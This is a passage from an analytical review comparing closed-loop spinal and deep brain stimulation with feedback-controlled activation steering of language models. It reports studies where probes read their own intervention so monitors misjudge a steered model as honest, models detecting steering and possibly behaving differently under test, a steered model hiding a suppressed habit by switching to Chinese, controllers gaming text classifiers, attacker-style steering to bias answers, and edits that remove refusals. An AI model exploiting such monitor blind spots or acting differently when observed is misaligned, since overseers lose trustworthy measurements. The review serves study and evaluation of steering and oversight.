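Each step multiplies the error by 1 − gK, so the error shrinks as long as gK lies between 0 and 2. With K = 1.5, the loop is stable at g = 1. If the patient lies down and g doubles, each step multiplies the error by −2, and the current swings more and more widely. A designer therefore has to choose K for the most sensitive posture, even though this slows the correction in other postures.

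The derivative term limits overshoot, but it also amplifies noise in the measurement. Babu and colleagues kept their gains low for this reason.

### The Evoke trial

Saluda funded the Evoke trial, which tested its device of the same name at 13 centres in the United States. The trial randomly assigned 134 people with severe back and leg pain to closed-loop or open-loop stimulation, 67 to each. Both groups had the same stimulator and programming procedure, and differed only in whether the feedback was on. Patients, investigators and the staff who assessed outcomes did not know who was in which group. This design is much stronger than ADAPT-PD's.

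Patients first tried stimulation through temporary leads for about six days. Those whose pain fell by at least half could have the permanent implant, and 113 did. The main outcome was the share of patients whose pain had fallen by at least half. *Long-term safety and efficacy of closed-loop spinal cord stimulation* (2020) reports the results for the first year, Chakravarthy and colleagues report the second, and Mekhail and colleagues report the third.

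| Time after implant | Closed loop | Open loop | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 82.3% | 60.3% | 21.9 (6.6 to 37.3) |
| 12 months | 83.1% | 61.0% | 22.0 (6.3 to 37.7) |
| 24 months | 79.1% | 53.7% | 25.4 |
| 36 months | 77.6% | 49.3% | 28.4 (12.8 to 43.9) |

In the first year, patients counted as successes only if they had not increased their pain medication, but at 36 months success was judged by pain alone. Over three years, average pain fell from about 82 out of 100 to 25 with closed-loop stimulation and 38 with open-loop. With closed-loop stimulation, 45% of patients improved meaningfully in every area where they had been impaired, such as sleep, mood and physical function, compared with 28% with open-loop. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Adverse events did not differ significantly between the groups.

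The three-year figures rely partly on earlier scores, because only 86 of the 134 patients completed the last visit and the analysis generally used the most recent score for the others. A patient who left while doing well therefore still counts as a success. This probably inflates both success rates more than the difference between them, because similar numbers of patients left each group.

After two years, patients could try the other mode, still without being told which one they were using. Of the 40 who did, 32 chose closed-loop stimulation. By the end, at least 18 patients from the open-loop group were using it, but the analysis still counted them as open-loop, which should have narrowed the gap between the groups, if anything.

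#### Critics and independent evidence

Maher and Littlewood (2020), in *Unanswered questions from the Evoke trial*, doubt that the blinding worked. Patients learned during consent how the two modes differed, and the two groups then adjusted their stimulators differently. A patient who noticed that the stimulation stayed steady during a cough could have guessed that it was closed-loop. They also point out that the trial had no placebo group and that, in its first report, only 4 of 16 secondary outcomes were significantly better with closed-loop stimulation.

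They cite a review of eight placebo-controlled trials in which spinal cord stimulation reduced pain by about 1 point out of 10 more than placebo did. In Evoke, the gap between the two modes after three years was 1.3 points on the same scale. If both figures are right, feedback adds at least as much relief as stimulation itself did in the older trials. That is possible if older stimulators often gave too low a dose, but expectation may also have contributed to the gap. Mekhail and colleagues reply that the placebo trials were short and had methodological weaknesses.

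Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the trial. EUnetHTA 21's *JCAMD002 Assessment Report* (2023) comes from public agencies whose assessors declared no conflicts of interest. However, they worked from a dossier that Saluda submitted, and Evoke was the only randomised trial they included. NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence*, a briefing for the British health service, notes that neither of the two company-funded studies it examined compared the device with a stimulator that the service routinely uses. Pope, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical utility of ECAP dosing in a real-world population*, found clear improvements at 22 American sites, but all their patients had closed-loop stimulation, so the study can't show what the feedback contributed.

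Medtronic has tested its own ECAP-controlled device against open-loop stimulation in 42 patients, but that trial took place in the clinic and measured uncomfortable stimulation rather than pain relief. Chakravarthy and colleagues, several of whom work for Medtronic, describe Evoke as the only randomised trial to show that ECAP control relieves pain better. Feedback probably helps these patients, but the estimate of how much it helps comes from one trial by the manufacturer of the device tested.

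### A steadier dose or a larger one

The two groups in Evoke received similar currents, averaging 6.6 and 6.0 milliamperes, and had their devices on about three quarters of the time. But the nerve fibres' response, which reflects the dose that reached them, was twice as large with feedback. The most frequent ECAP was 19.8 microvolts in the closed-loop group and 9.8 in the open-loop group, so Evoke did not compare the two methods at the same dose.

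It also compared steady and unsteady doses. At 12 months, the response was within the patient's therapeutic range 95.2% of the time with feedback and 47.9% without. In open-loop patients, the response was below the range 48.3% of the time and seldom above it, because they tended to turn the current down.

Suppose pain relief requires a response between 10 and 30 microvolts, and a fixed current produces 5 when the patient stands, 15 when sitting and 40 when lying down. The average is 20, but only the sitting response is in range. A feedback loop that holds the response at 20 keeps the same average but is always in range, so steadiness alone can help. If the patient finds 40 unbearable and halves the fixed current, the responses become 2.5, 7.5 and 20. The average falls to 10, and only the response when lying down is in range. Compared with this lower setting, the feedback loop makes the response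 both steadier and larger on average.

Parker and colleagues, who work for Saluda, propose much the same explanation. They assume that relief begins once the fibres respond and grows with the response, while side effects begin above the patient's maximum comfortable level. They illustrate this explanation with two patients from the trial. The open-loop patient had 61.4% of pulses in range and 11.8% above it, compared with 97.6% and 0.3% for the closed-loop patient. But they chose these two patients to show the contrast, and they made up the curves that link response to relief.

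A third group of patients could help show whether the benefit comes from steadiness or from the larger dose. They would have feedback, but with a target low enough to match the average response of the open-loop group. If they did as well as the other closed-loop patients, steadiness would explain the benefit. The answer hardly matters for treatment, since patients may tolerate the larger dose only because feedback keeps it steady. It matters more for language models, because a developer can increase α without feedback and there is no patient to turn it back down.

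A device can control the ECAP perfectly without relieving pain, because the signal shows only how strongly the touch fibres responded to a pulse. Chakravarthy and colleagues warn that it does not indicate the correct dose, and that nobody has found a measure of dose that reliably predicts relief. The patient and the doctor still have to choose the target by how the patient feels. In effect, a fast loop in the device holds the dose steady, while a slow loop of patient reports and clinic visits sets what the dose should be.

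### Feedback steering

Software adds exactly αv every time, so the steering vector reaches its target unchanged. The strength of the model's response varies with the prompt, so the counterpart of g is the model's sensitivity to steering on a particular prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues released PID steering in October 2025. It applies control theory from one layer to the next, using errors calculated from training examples. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary steering behaves like a proportional controller and leaves a steady-state error. In tests on a randomly initialised network and on Qwen 2.5 3B, the error levelled off above zero with proportional control alone. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

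The benefit for the model's output was smaller. In Gemma 2 2B, 4.2% of outputs were toxic without steering, 0.68% with the closest method that lacked the two extra terms, and 0.51% with PID steering. The figures for Llama 3 8B were 5.8%, 1.2% and 0.7%. The ranges over ten runs overlap in both models. These results suggest that control theory can help design a good constant vector, but they don't test whether it helps correct the dose for each prompt.

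#### A robot arm that barely moved higher

The robot controller of Babu and colleagues (June 2026) corrects the dose while the model runs, using the arm's measured height or speed. On four sets of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 71% of the time without steering. With PID control, it succeeded 71% of the time when steered for more height and 73% when steered for more speed. The strongest constant steering cut success to 27% for height and under 2% for speed.

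The controller hardly changed the movement, and it is easy to preserve a robot's performance by barely steering it, so that result is weaker evidence for feedback than it looks. Average speed rose from 14.2 to 14.3 centimetres per second, against a target of 30. Average height changed by at most 4 millimetres in any of the task sets, although the target was twice the starting height. Constant steering at half the maximum strength also kept success at 71% in the height test.

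A second benchmark gives better evidence. A measure of how far and how long the robot's arm stayed above a set height rose by 21% with PID control and 23% with constant steering. The robot succeeded in 46% of tasks with PID control, 12.5% with constant steering and 40% without steering. But Babu and colleagues report results for only one strength of constant steering on this benchmark, and a weaker one might have lowered the success rate less.

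They also trained a controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both steering and completing the task. On the first four task sets, it raised success to 74% and 76%, above the unsteered robot's rate, but average speed was again about 14.2. The controller may have learned mainly to complete the task, since this also earned a reward.

#### Feedback against a constant of the same average strength

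*Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most informative comparison of controllers. It studies how an attacker could bias the answers of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a row of blanks, predicts them all at once, keeps some of the words and predicts the rest again. Software can therefore measure an answer's probability, adjust α, and measure it again before the answer becomes final.

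The task was 400 multiple-choice questions that gave too little information to choose between two options. The controller used a proportional and an integral term to raise the probability of one of them towards 0.9. The table shows how far each method shifted the model's choices towards that option and away from the other. An output was invalid if it didn't begin with an answer letter.

| How α is set | Shift, percentage points | Invalid outputs |
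|---|---|---|
| Constant, tuned (α = 4) | 2.8 | 2.3% |
| Constant, same average as feedback (α = 3.28) | 1.7 | 20.8% |
| Separate constant per question, same average as feedback on that question | 6.7 | 13.4% |
| Proportional-integral control across layers, without reading the answer | 1.3 | 0.0% |
| Proportional-integral feedback | 14.9 | 7.8% |
| The same, with a derivative term | 14.2 | 8.8% |

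At the same average strength, feedback shifted the answers almost nine times as far as a constant α and produced fewer than half as many invalid outputs. The third row is a stricter control that gives each question the average strength the feedback controller used on it, so it already includes the benefit of steering harder on the questions that need it. It produced less than half the shift that feedback did, so most of feedback's advantage came from adjusting α while the model worked on a question.

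The advantage in invalid outputs is less certain because, oddly, constant steering at 4 produced far fewer of them than the weaker constant of 3.28. This suggests that small changes in strength can have erratic effects on this model. The control across layers, which Hashmi and colleagues adapted from PID steering, achieved almost nothing. It also used a different steering direction, so the missing measurement may not be the only reason.

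Feedback did not outperform a constant α on every model. On a second diffusion model, LLaDA-MoE, a tuned constant shifted the answers by 22.6 points and feedback by 20.3. On a third, Dream, feedback did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Hashmi and colleagues attribute these results to how much the required strength varies between questions. If every question needs about the same α, a constant can supply it, just as a fixed current would suit a patient whose spinal cord never moved.

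This kind of control is harder in an ordinary language model, which predicts each token once and then moves to the next. The controller can therefore use the effect it measures on one token only when it sets the steering strength for the next. Software could calculate the same token at several steering strengths before choosing, but each attempt would require rerunning the steered layer and all later ones.

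### A sensor that reads its own intervention

Feedback can fail completely while the controller reports no error. A probe that computes a score s = w · h will, after steering, read

s' = s + α(w · v)

If the steering vector v and the probe direction w are the same unit vector, adding αv raises the probe's score by exactly α, whether or not any later layer uses that direction. Suppose a developer wants an honesty score of 3 and the current score is 1. The controller adds 2v, which raises the score to 3. The error is now zero, so the controller stops increasing the dose, but the model may still lie. Any monitor that applies the same probe to the steered activations will also classify the model as honest.

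In Kirin's experiments, steering along a direction that predicted correct answers did not make the answers more accurate, which suggests that the risk is real. The risk also applies to methods that set a target for the projection onto v, such as the one by Skifstad and colleagues. These methods reach the target by construction, so reaching it is not evidence that the behaviour changed.

Pain stimulators have an electrical version of the problem. Each pulse leaves a voltage at the recording electrodes that is large compared with the nerve fibres' response. If the device counts some of this artefact as response, it partly regulates its own output. Suppose that at dose u the artefact adds 3u to the true response gu, and the target for the combined reading is 4. When g is 1, the controller settles at u = 1, and the true response is 1. When g falls to 0.5, the controller raises u only to 4/3.5,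 or 1.14. The reading is still 4, but the true response has dropped to 0.57. A fixed dose would have given 0.50, so the loop recovers only about a seventh of the lost response.

Engineers reduce the artefact with filters, but Chakravarthy and colleagues warn that one common method can overestimate or underestimate the ECAP. The correction is easier in software, which can calculate steering's direct contribution to the score, α(w · v), exactly and subtract it. At the steered layer, however, this only recovers the score from before steering, which doesn't measure steering's effect.

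Moving the probe to a later layer isn't enough either. Much of αv carries forward unchanged, because later layers only add to it. A probe at layer 20 with a similar direction can therefore detect a push from layer 15 even if none of the layers in between responded to it. Subtracting αv before applying the probe would remove most of this effect and leave mainly the changes those layers made. That would be the closest counterpart of a clean ECAP, and would show that the push had affected the network, but not that the behaviour had changed.

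### Where to measure the effect

A better sensor measures the effect after it appears in the model's behaviour. Software can do this without extra equipment by steering only at layer 15 and reading the probe there just before adding the vector. The layers up to that point never receive the added vector, so earlier steering can influence the reading only through the words the model has already written. The reading can still be wrong about those words, but the controller can't move it to its target without changing the text.

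The probability of an answer is even closer to the behaviour, and it worked for Hashmi and colleagues because their questions had single-letter answers. The preference for the target option was 39.5 points when that option was A, but averaged only 5.3 points when it was B or C. A test with the options in a fixed order could therefore have made the controller look far better or worse than it was. In free text, no single token represents honesty or politeness, so the sensor would have to be a separate classifier that reads the finished text. An unsteered copy of the model could serve as the classifier, since it would read the text without the added vector.

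For an agent, the best measurement is often the result of its actions. Babu and colleagues measured the robot arm's height, which the controller could change only by moving the arm, so the measurement revealed how small the controller's effect was. If they had used a probe for "upward movement" along the steering direction instead, the reading could have reached its target while the arm stayed where it was.

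Measurements further from the activations take longer to arrive, and a controller that waits for a whole sentence has to make smaller corrections to stay stable. A steering system could use two loops, as pain treatment does. The fast loop would hold an activation near its target at every token, while the slower one would check the text or the outcome and change the target if the behaviour was still wrong.

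A controller can also exploit a classifier that reads only text, for instance by making the output too incoherent to count as toxic. The final evaluation therefore needs measures the controller never receives, just as the Evoke trial evaluated its device by pain scores rather than by ECAPs.

Developers can check a sensor before closing the loop by steering a range of prompts at several fixed strengths α. They would then plot the sensor's reading and an independent measure of behaviour against α, as Parker and colleagues plotted the nerve response against the current. If the reading rises while the behaviour stays the same, feedback from that sensor will reduce the measured error without changing the behaviour.

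## Loss of effect over time and adaptation to the intervention

The same dose of deep brain stimulation can become less effective over time. Doctors worry about this most in essential tremor, which makes people's hands shake when they use them. Stimulating the thalamus usually calms the tremor at first, but in many patients the tremor gradually returns.

The review *Habituation After Deep Brain Stimulation in Tremor Syndromes* (2021) traces descriptions of the problem back to a 1996 report by Benabid and colleagues on 100 patients, 80 with Parkinson's disease and 20 with essential tremor. For some patients, doctors had to keep raising the stimulation until side effects ruled out any further increase. Benabid called this tolerance, the older name for habituation.

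### Separating habituation from the disease

Essential tremor also gets worse by itself, so a patient whose tremor returns has not necessarily habituated. The review reserves the term for benefit that fades despite a well-placed electrode and the best available settings, when disease progression doesn't explain the loss. To estimate it, doctors score the tremor with the stimulator off and on, at two visits years apart:

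benefit = tremor score off − tremor score on

Suppose a patient's tremor score in the first year is 40 with the stimulator off and 15 with it on, a benefit of 25 points. In the fifth year the scores are 50 and 30, a benefit of 20. The score with stimulation has doubled, but 10 of the 15 extra points also appear with the stimulator off, so they come from the disease. The other 5 are lost benefit, a fifth of the original effect.

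The calculation can easily miss habituation. Many patients have rebound tremor, which is much worse than their tremor before surgery and lasts for a while after the stimulator is turned off. If rebound raises the fifth-year score to 55, the calculated benefit is 25 again, which hides the loss. The stun effect of surgery also lowers the first score without stimulation, which makes the early benefit look too small. Conversely, the effects of poorly placed electrodes or poor settings can be mistaken for habituation.

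The review found seven long-term studies of essential tremor that allowed this calculation. All but one showed a loss, and the estimates ranged from 4% to 42% of the original effect. One study spans nearly the whole range. Between 6 and 36 months, the loss was 4% in patients with stimulation on one side of the brain and 41% in those with stimulation on both. *Rescue Thalamotomy for Habituation to Deep Brain Stimulation in Essential Tremor* (Kiselev and Babchenko, 2026) reports the 4% to 42% range as the share of patients affected, which seems to be a mistake.

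These numbers are rough. For most of the studies, nobody knows whether the loss was statistically significant. In five of the studies, between 24% and 59% of patients dropped out or were excluded, often because their tremor was getting worse, so the true loss may be larger. Only one group checked whether electrode position affected the result.

Habituation can also be fast. In a study the review describes, Barbe and colleagues optimised the stimulation settings of patients with essential tremor and saw an immediate improvement, which was gone ten weeks later. Of the 21 patients who agreed to be followed, 16 completed the assessment, and two of the other five left because their tremor had become unacceptable. A placebo response to the new settings could also fade in ten weeks, but it wouldn't leave patients worse off than before.

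#### Whether it is real

Fasano (2019), in *Tremor Habituation to Deep Brain Stimulation*, calls tolerance to stimulation an example of science based on "eminence rather than evidence", because few publications had examined it. The reported share of patients who lose benefit ranges from none to 73%. *Management of essential tremor deep brain stimulation-induced side effects* cites a study in which patients without a stimulator got worse at about the same rate as patients with one, which suggests that the disease causes the worsening. It also cites a study of 97 people with essential or dystonic tremor, some followed for 13 years, in which the benefit lasted.

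Paschen and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the decline, using assessors who did not know whether the stimulator was on. They attributed 13% of the worsening on stimulation to habituation and the rest to the disease. According to the 2021 review, 13% is too low because the fading effect of surgery probably inflated the disease's share.

Disease progression probably explains most of the slow decline over years. It can't easily explain a loss within ten weeks, since essential tremor doesn't progress that fast. Habituation therefore seems real, but smaller and less common than the highest estimates suggest.

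### Why more current is a poor answer

Turning up the current when tremor returns often helps for a while, but then the tremor comes back, sometimes worse. *The role of the motor thalamus in deep brain stimulation* reports that the stimulation energy patients need rises faster in essential tremor than in Parkinson's tremor or tremor after a stroke.

Repeated increases in stimulation can cause ataxia, a loss of coordination with slurred speech, an unsteady walk and a new kind of tremor. In one large series, a third of patients developed it. The ataxia usually clears after several days without stimulation, often leaving a tremor that is easier to live with. A controller that raised the dose whenever tremor returned, as one with an integral term would, could cause ataxia without a doctor making any decision.

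Doctors have tried several other remedies. The table combines the 2021 review with *Deep Brain Stimulation for Tremor*, another review.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Alternating between two good settings every week | Less loss of benefit than fixed settings after 12 weeks, in one study |
| Alternating every day | No better than fixed settings after 10 weeks, in another study |
| Cycling on and off in blocks of 1 to 30 seconds | Helpful in three patients with Parkinson's tremor |
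| Switching off at night | Common advice without controlled studies; some patients habituated anyway |
| A "holiday" of several days | Some patients regain benefit, but usually not for long |
| Stimulating only on demand | No controlled test |

Weekly changes appeared to work in one study and daily changes did not in another, but chance or differences between the patients could explain the contrast. Nobody appears to have published a larger trial of either schedule since.

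Switching stimulation off at night is also hard for the patients who most need a remedy, because those whose benefit is fading often describe stronger rebound. Kiselev and Babchenko treated a 68-year-old man whose tremor began to return three months after his implant. A year of reprogramming failed, so surgeons destroyed a small part of his thalamus with heat. Severe rebound delayed control of his tremor for another six weeks.

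Stimulation on demand is the remedy that matters most for closed-loop devices. If constant exposure causes the nervous system to adapt, a device that stimulates less might preserve the benefit. Benabid's group saw more tolerance in patients who had continuous, higher-intensity stimulation, but people with severe tremor need more stimulation, so severity may explain the difference. Settling the question would take a randomised comparison of continuous and on-demand stimulation, with patients scored with stimulation on and off at the start and after several years.

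The nervous system can also adapt in ways that help the treatment. In dystonia, which causes involuntary muscle contractions, the full benefit of deep brain stimulation can take months to develop, and in epilepsy, seizures keep declining for years under responsive neurostimulation. Reducing exposure to stimulation might weaken these effects.

### Nothing accumulates in frozen weights

A language model with frozen weights can't build up tolerance from one conversation to the next. Apart from randomness and software changes, the same prompt and steering vector produce the same answer every day. An assistant that saves notes between conversations is a partial exception, because notes written under steering can enter later prompts. Otherwise, there is no reason to gate a model's steering in the hope that less exposure will preserve its effect.

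The benefit of steering can still decline after deployment if people bring new topics or learn how to get around the gate. This resembles disease progression more than habituation, and the comparison doctors use can identify it. A developer would run last year's prompts and this month's prompts, each with steering on and off. If the difference between on and off has shrunk only for the new prompts, the decline comes from the change in prompts rather than a change in how the model responds to the vector.

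### Compensation within one pass

Within a single pass through a network, later parts can offset a change made earlier. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer caused another to partly compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect after disabling single attention heads in several families of models. The repair was incomplete, varied from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overcorrected.

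This looks like a network reacting to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons by a factor λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. The support that a later unit gives to the right verdict followed a straight line:

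E(λ) = own + γλ

If own = 1 and γ = −2, the unit normally contributes −1, which opposes the verdict, and contributes +1 when the core signal is removed. The same rule produces both values, but an experimenter who compares only these two states could conclude that the unit had started compensating for the loss. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at values in between, although the response levelled off once the signal was more than fully reversed.

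If steering meets the same kind of opposition, the loss is a fixed share of the effect. A vector that would otherwise shift the output by 10 might shift it by only 7. This loss would be present from the first use, so it isn't habituation, and developers who choose α by its effect on the output have already allowed for it. But Ahmad and colleagues tested the rule on only two narrow tasks, and the variation Rushing and Nanda saw between prompts suggests that the right α may vary too.

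#### Fading and growth between layers

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tracked an added vector through Llama 3.1 8B and found that the part of the resulting change that lay along the vector shrank exponentially from layer to layer. The effect on the output does not necessarily shrink too, because a later layer may have turned the vector into something else, such as a higher probability for certain words.

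*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) gives a clearer case of correction. It steered a diffusion language model's internal estimate of its progress in generating the text. After a change at layer 6, probes in the last layers read almost the same as without steering, and steering at early layers had little effect on the model's behaviour. Only extreme targets left a lasting difference.

But later layers can also amplify a small edit, and edits at several layers can add up, so *Reflection Steering* (2026) measures this growth before choosing where to steer. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses a test that could help with choosing a steering strength. It rotates an early activation towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and finds the smallest angle that produces a clear response near the end of the network. Below that angle, steering would have little effect,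 so halving α could remove most of the benefit.

### Recovery during an answer

A model can also correct itself while it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while steering every token towards an unrelated subject. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation, although the steering was still on. A separate judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the next one 75.

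Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart, so the steering caused the restarts. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it would miss any answer that drifted back to the topic without comment.

To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic openings from these answers. The unsteered copy restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of its restarts led to a better answer. The steered model restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of its restarts led to a better answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart without the model sensing the steering vector, and steering makes recovery harder.

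Something else may help the model stay on topic afterwards. The table gives relevance scores for continuations that Llama wrote while steering was on.

| What came before the continuation | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| A clean, on-topic opening of matching length | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic text explains about half of the recovery. Selection could explain part of the rest, because the last row includes only answers that had already improved, while the other two rows include fresh attempts.

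A prompt that told the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Such recoveries could protect a model against hostile steering, but they could equally weaken steering that a developer wants. McKenzie and colleagues tested steering towards irrelevant topics. Nobody knows whether a model would restart as often when the vector pushes it towards honesty or caution, which makes an answer look less obviously wrong than going off topic does.

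Steering can also hold throughout a long answer. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered a small Qwen model away from checking its own work by adding a vector at each paragraph break in its reasoning. The average number of paragraphs per answer that opened with doubt fell from 13.5 to 0.7, so the habit could not have returned often later in the answer.

However, that count depends on English words such as "Wait", and the behaviour can continue in another form. In one example, when a different method banned such words, the model wrote its checks in Chinese. Under Vitenko's own steering, the model switched to Chinese in 37% of its answers to hard problems. A developer who measures only the usual form of a behaviour may record success when the model still does the same thing in another way.

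### Models that detect steering

In 2025 Jack Lindsey reported that some Claude models could detect when he had added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to their activations, and could sometimes name the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied the effect in open models. At a moderate steering strength, Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8% of the added vectors, with no false alarms. When the researchers removed the direction linked to refusal, it reported 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials without a vector. Refusal training seems to make the model deny detecting the vectors.

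The ability to detect an added vector appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Before any such training, Gemma reported a vector about 40% of the time whether there was one or not. Models also detected fewer vectors and raised more false alarms when the prompt didn't mention that someone might have added a thought, and prompts in ordinary use don't mention this.

A model can answer "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected vector without having detected one. Llama 3.1 8B appeared 97% accurate in a test by Hahami and colleagues, but the vector increased its tendency to say yes by just as much when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes the same flaw in yes-or-no tests of small models.

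Hahami and colleagues then used a task that a model can't solve just by tending to answer "yes". They added the vector to one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. Llama was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, but only when they added the vector in the first few layers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found results above chance in three small models. Random vectors of the same size did not help those models find the right position. According to *Steering Awareness* (2025), developers can also train a model to detect steering, and this training redirects a pathway that the model already has.

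These experiments measured what the models reported, not whether they counteracted the steering, and a model could detect a vector without resisting it. The more immediate concern is that a model that can tell it is being steered during a test might behave differently for that reason, so a developer can't assume that a steered test run shows only the direct effect of the vector.

### What remains after the gate closes

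When a gate closes, the software stops adding the vector, but the steered words stay in the context. In the coin-flip experiments, a few steered tokens were enough to introduce a frightening subject, and the model then kept writing about it. Such text prolongs the effect of steering, unlike habituation, which shortens it.

The model also stores activations from earlier tokens and reuses them. *Latent Introspection* (2026) added a concept while the model read an earlier part of the conversation, and stopped adding it before the model began its answer. The model could still detect the addition, even though it had written no steered text. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changed the stored values once, after the model had read the prompt, so that later tokens would use the changed values. In Kirin's looped model, the effect of an added direction lasted about 32 tokens.

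Software can remove the stored part exactly by reprocessing the same text without the steering vector, but the words remain unless it also rewrites them.

A developer can measure what remains by running the same conversation three ways. Suppose steering makes replies more formal, and the tenth reply gets these scores:

| Steering | Formality of the tenth reply |
|---|---|
| Never on | 20 |
| On for nine replies, then off | 50 |
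| On throughout | 70 |

The vector now contributes 20 points and the earlier steering contributes 30. If the middle score were below 20, the model would show something like rebound. No published study seems to have looked for this after a gate closes. The closest evidence comes from the unsteered copy that continued off-topic openings. It usually didn't restart, so carry-over seems more likely than rebound.

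Carry-over can raise the effective dose even when α stays the same. According to *KV Cache Steering*, steering at every token compounds because each new token draws on activations that the vector has already changed. This may help explain why Qwen3-8B gave fewer and fewer useful replies over 20 turns of constant steering. The model was repeating itself, which is a sign of too much steering, so a higher α would probably have made it worse, just as more stimulation current worsens ataxia. A developer who saw only the decline might mistake it for habituation and increase α.

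Steering also alters the activations that a gate's probe must read later, as Vitenko notes. Vitenko trained a probe on unsteered reasoning to predict when a useful check was about to begin, with an AUROC of 0.84, and used it to pause the steering at those points. Pausing at random saved 29.5% of tokens, compared with 20.1% for the probe, and accuracy was no lower. The altered activations may explain why the probe did no better than random pausing, but false alarms may explain it just as well, because useful checks made up only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt.

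### Retraining

A model's closest counterpart to a changing nervous system is further training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering into the weights of five models and then trained them on ordinary data. One edit suppressed refusals by removing or reducing the part of each activation that lies along a refusal direction d, which has length 1. Full removal has this effect:

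h' = h − (d · h)d

If d = (1, 0), the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The other edit strengthened a direction for short answers. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Stage | Harmful prompts refused | Length of brief answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 108 |
| After the edit | 6% | 61 |
| After the edit and training on example answers | 61% | 69 |
| After the edit and reinforcement learning | 7% | 59 |

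Refusals came back strongly after training on example answers, although only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. The edit was still in place, since training had restored only about 1% of the original strength along the refusal direction, so the refusals must have been produced in another way. The presence of an edit in the weights is therefore weak evidence that it still works.

The two kinds of training used different data, so the table can't show that reinforcement learning is safer. Models also differed widely. SOLAR 10.7B returned fully to its original refusal rate, while Llama 3 8B kept 56% of the edit's effect. Glass and colleagues recommend retesting the behaviour after any further training.

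This experiment resembles long-term stimulation because the edit was active during training, so the models could adapt to it. A developer would normally leave a gate's vector out of training, so the main risk is that the new model represents the behaviour differently. Related models often remain similar enough for old vectors to help. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between base, chat and mathematics versions of the same models, and most swaps gave some improvement. Kirin's probes for ranking answers also worked on sibling models without retraining. But Ying and colleagues found that chat training weakened the signal for lies told to please a user, so a developer has to check the vector and the threshold separately.

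The effects of steering can carry over to the next model through its training data. Vitenko trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the shortest correct solutions it had written under steering. The resulting model used 33% fewer tokens without any steering vector. Training on the shortest unsteered solutions barely reduced token use. If a company trains on conversations from a steered product, the next version may already have part of the intended behaviour, and the old α would then be too strong.

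If developers also make the gate's signal a training target, the model may learn to change the signal instead of the behaviour, a risk Kirin also raises.

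## Unintended effects and how far gating reduces them

Adaptive DBS controls symptoms about as well as continuous DBS, and gated steering usually changes the target behaviour about as much as constant steering. Much of the case for adaptive DBS and gated steering therefore depends on whether they cause less unintended harm.

### Why stimulation has side effects

Electric current spreads beyond its target. The subthalamic nucleus is about a centimetre long, and nerve fibres with other functions run beside it. Tripoliti, Tsuboi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech and Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease, Essential Tremor, and Dystonia*, reviewed 184 studies and mapped electrode positions to learn how stimulation impairs speech. When current spreads to the corticobulbar fibres, which carry commands from the cortex to the muscles of the face, tongue and throat, speech becomes strained.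 When it spreads to the pathway from the cerebellum through the thalamus to the cortex, speech loses coordination, as it does in the ataxia that too much current can cause in tremor patients.

Effects on speech therefore depend partly on electrode placement. In a study of 57 patients included in the review, speech improved when both electrodes were accurately placed in the subthalamic nucleus, while reversible speech problems were more common when electrodes were too close to the midline of the brain.

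Perfect placement would not remove every side effect, because the target has several functions. Besides movement, the subthalamic nucleus plays a part in emotion and in holding back actions. Buhmann, Huckhagel and colleagues (2017), in *Adverse events in deep brain stimulation*, looked for both psychiatric and neurological problems in their 123 patients. The same current can also improve one aspect of speech while worsening another. Tripoliti and colleagues found that DBS made it easier to hold a steady vowel but harder to speak in sentences. In essential tremor, DBS calms a trembling voice but makes slurring more likely, especially with electrodes on both sides.

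Parkinson's disease also damages speech, so stimulation is not responsible for all of the decline. Patients with subthalamic DBS were less intelligible than patients on the best drug treatment, but the difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Speech under adaptive stimulation

*Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease demonstrates reduced speech side effects* (Little, Tripoliti and colleagues, 2016) compared adaptive with continuous stimulation in eight patients, three to six days after surgery. Both modes used the voltage that worked best for adaptive stimulation. The conditions were in random order, and after 15 minutes in each, patients read aloud sentences totalling 110 words. A speech therapist who did not know the condition scored how much was intelligible, and two blinded specialists scored movement in videos of six of the patients.

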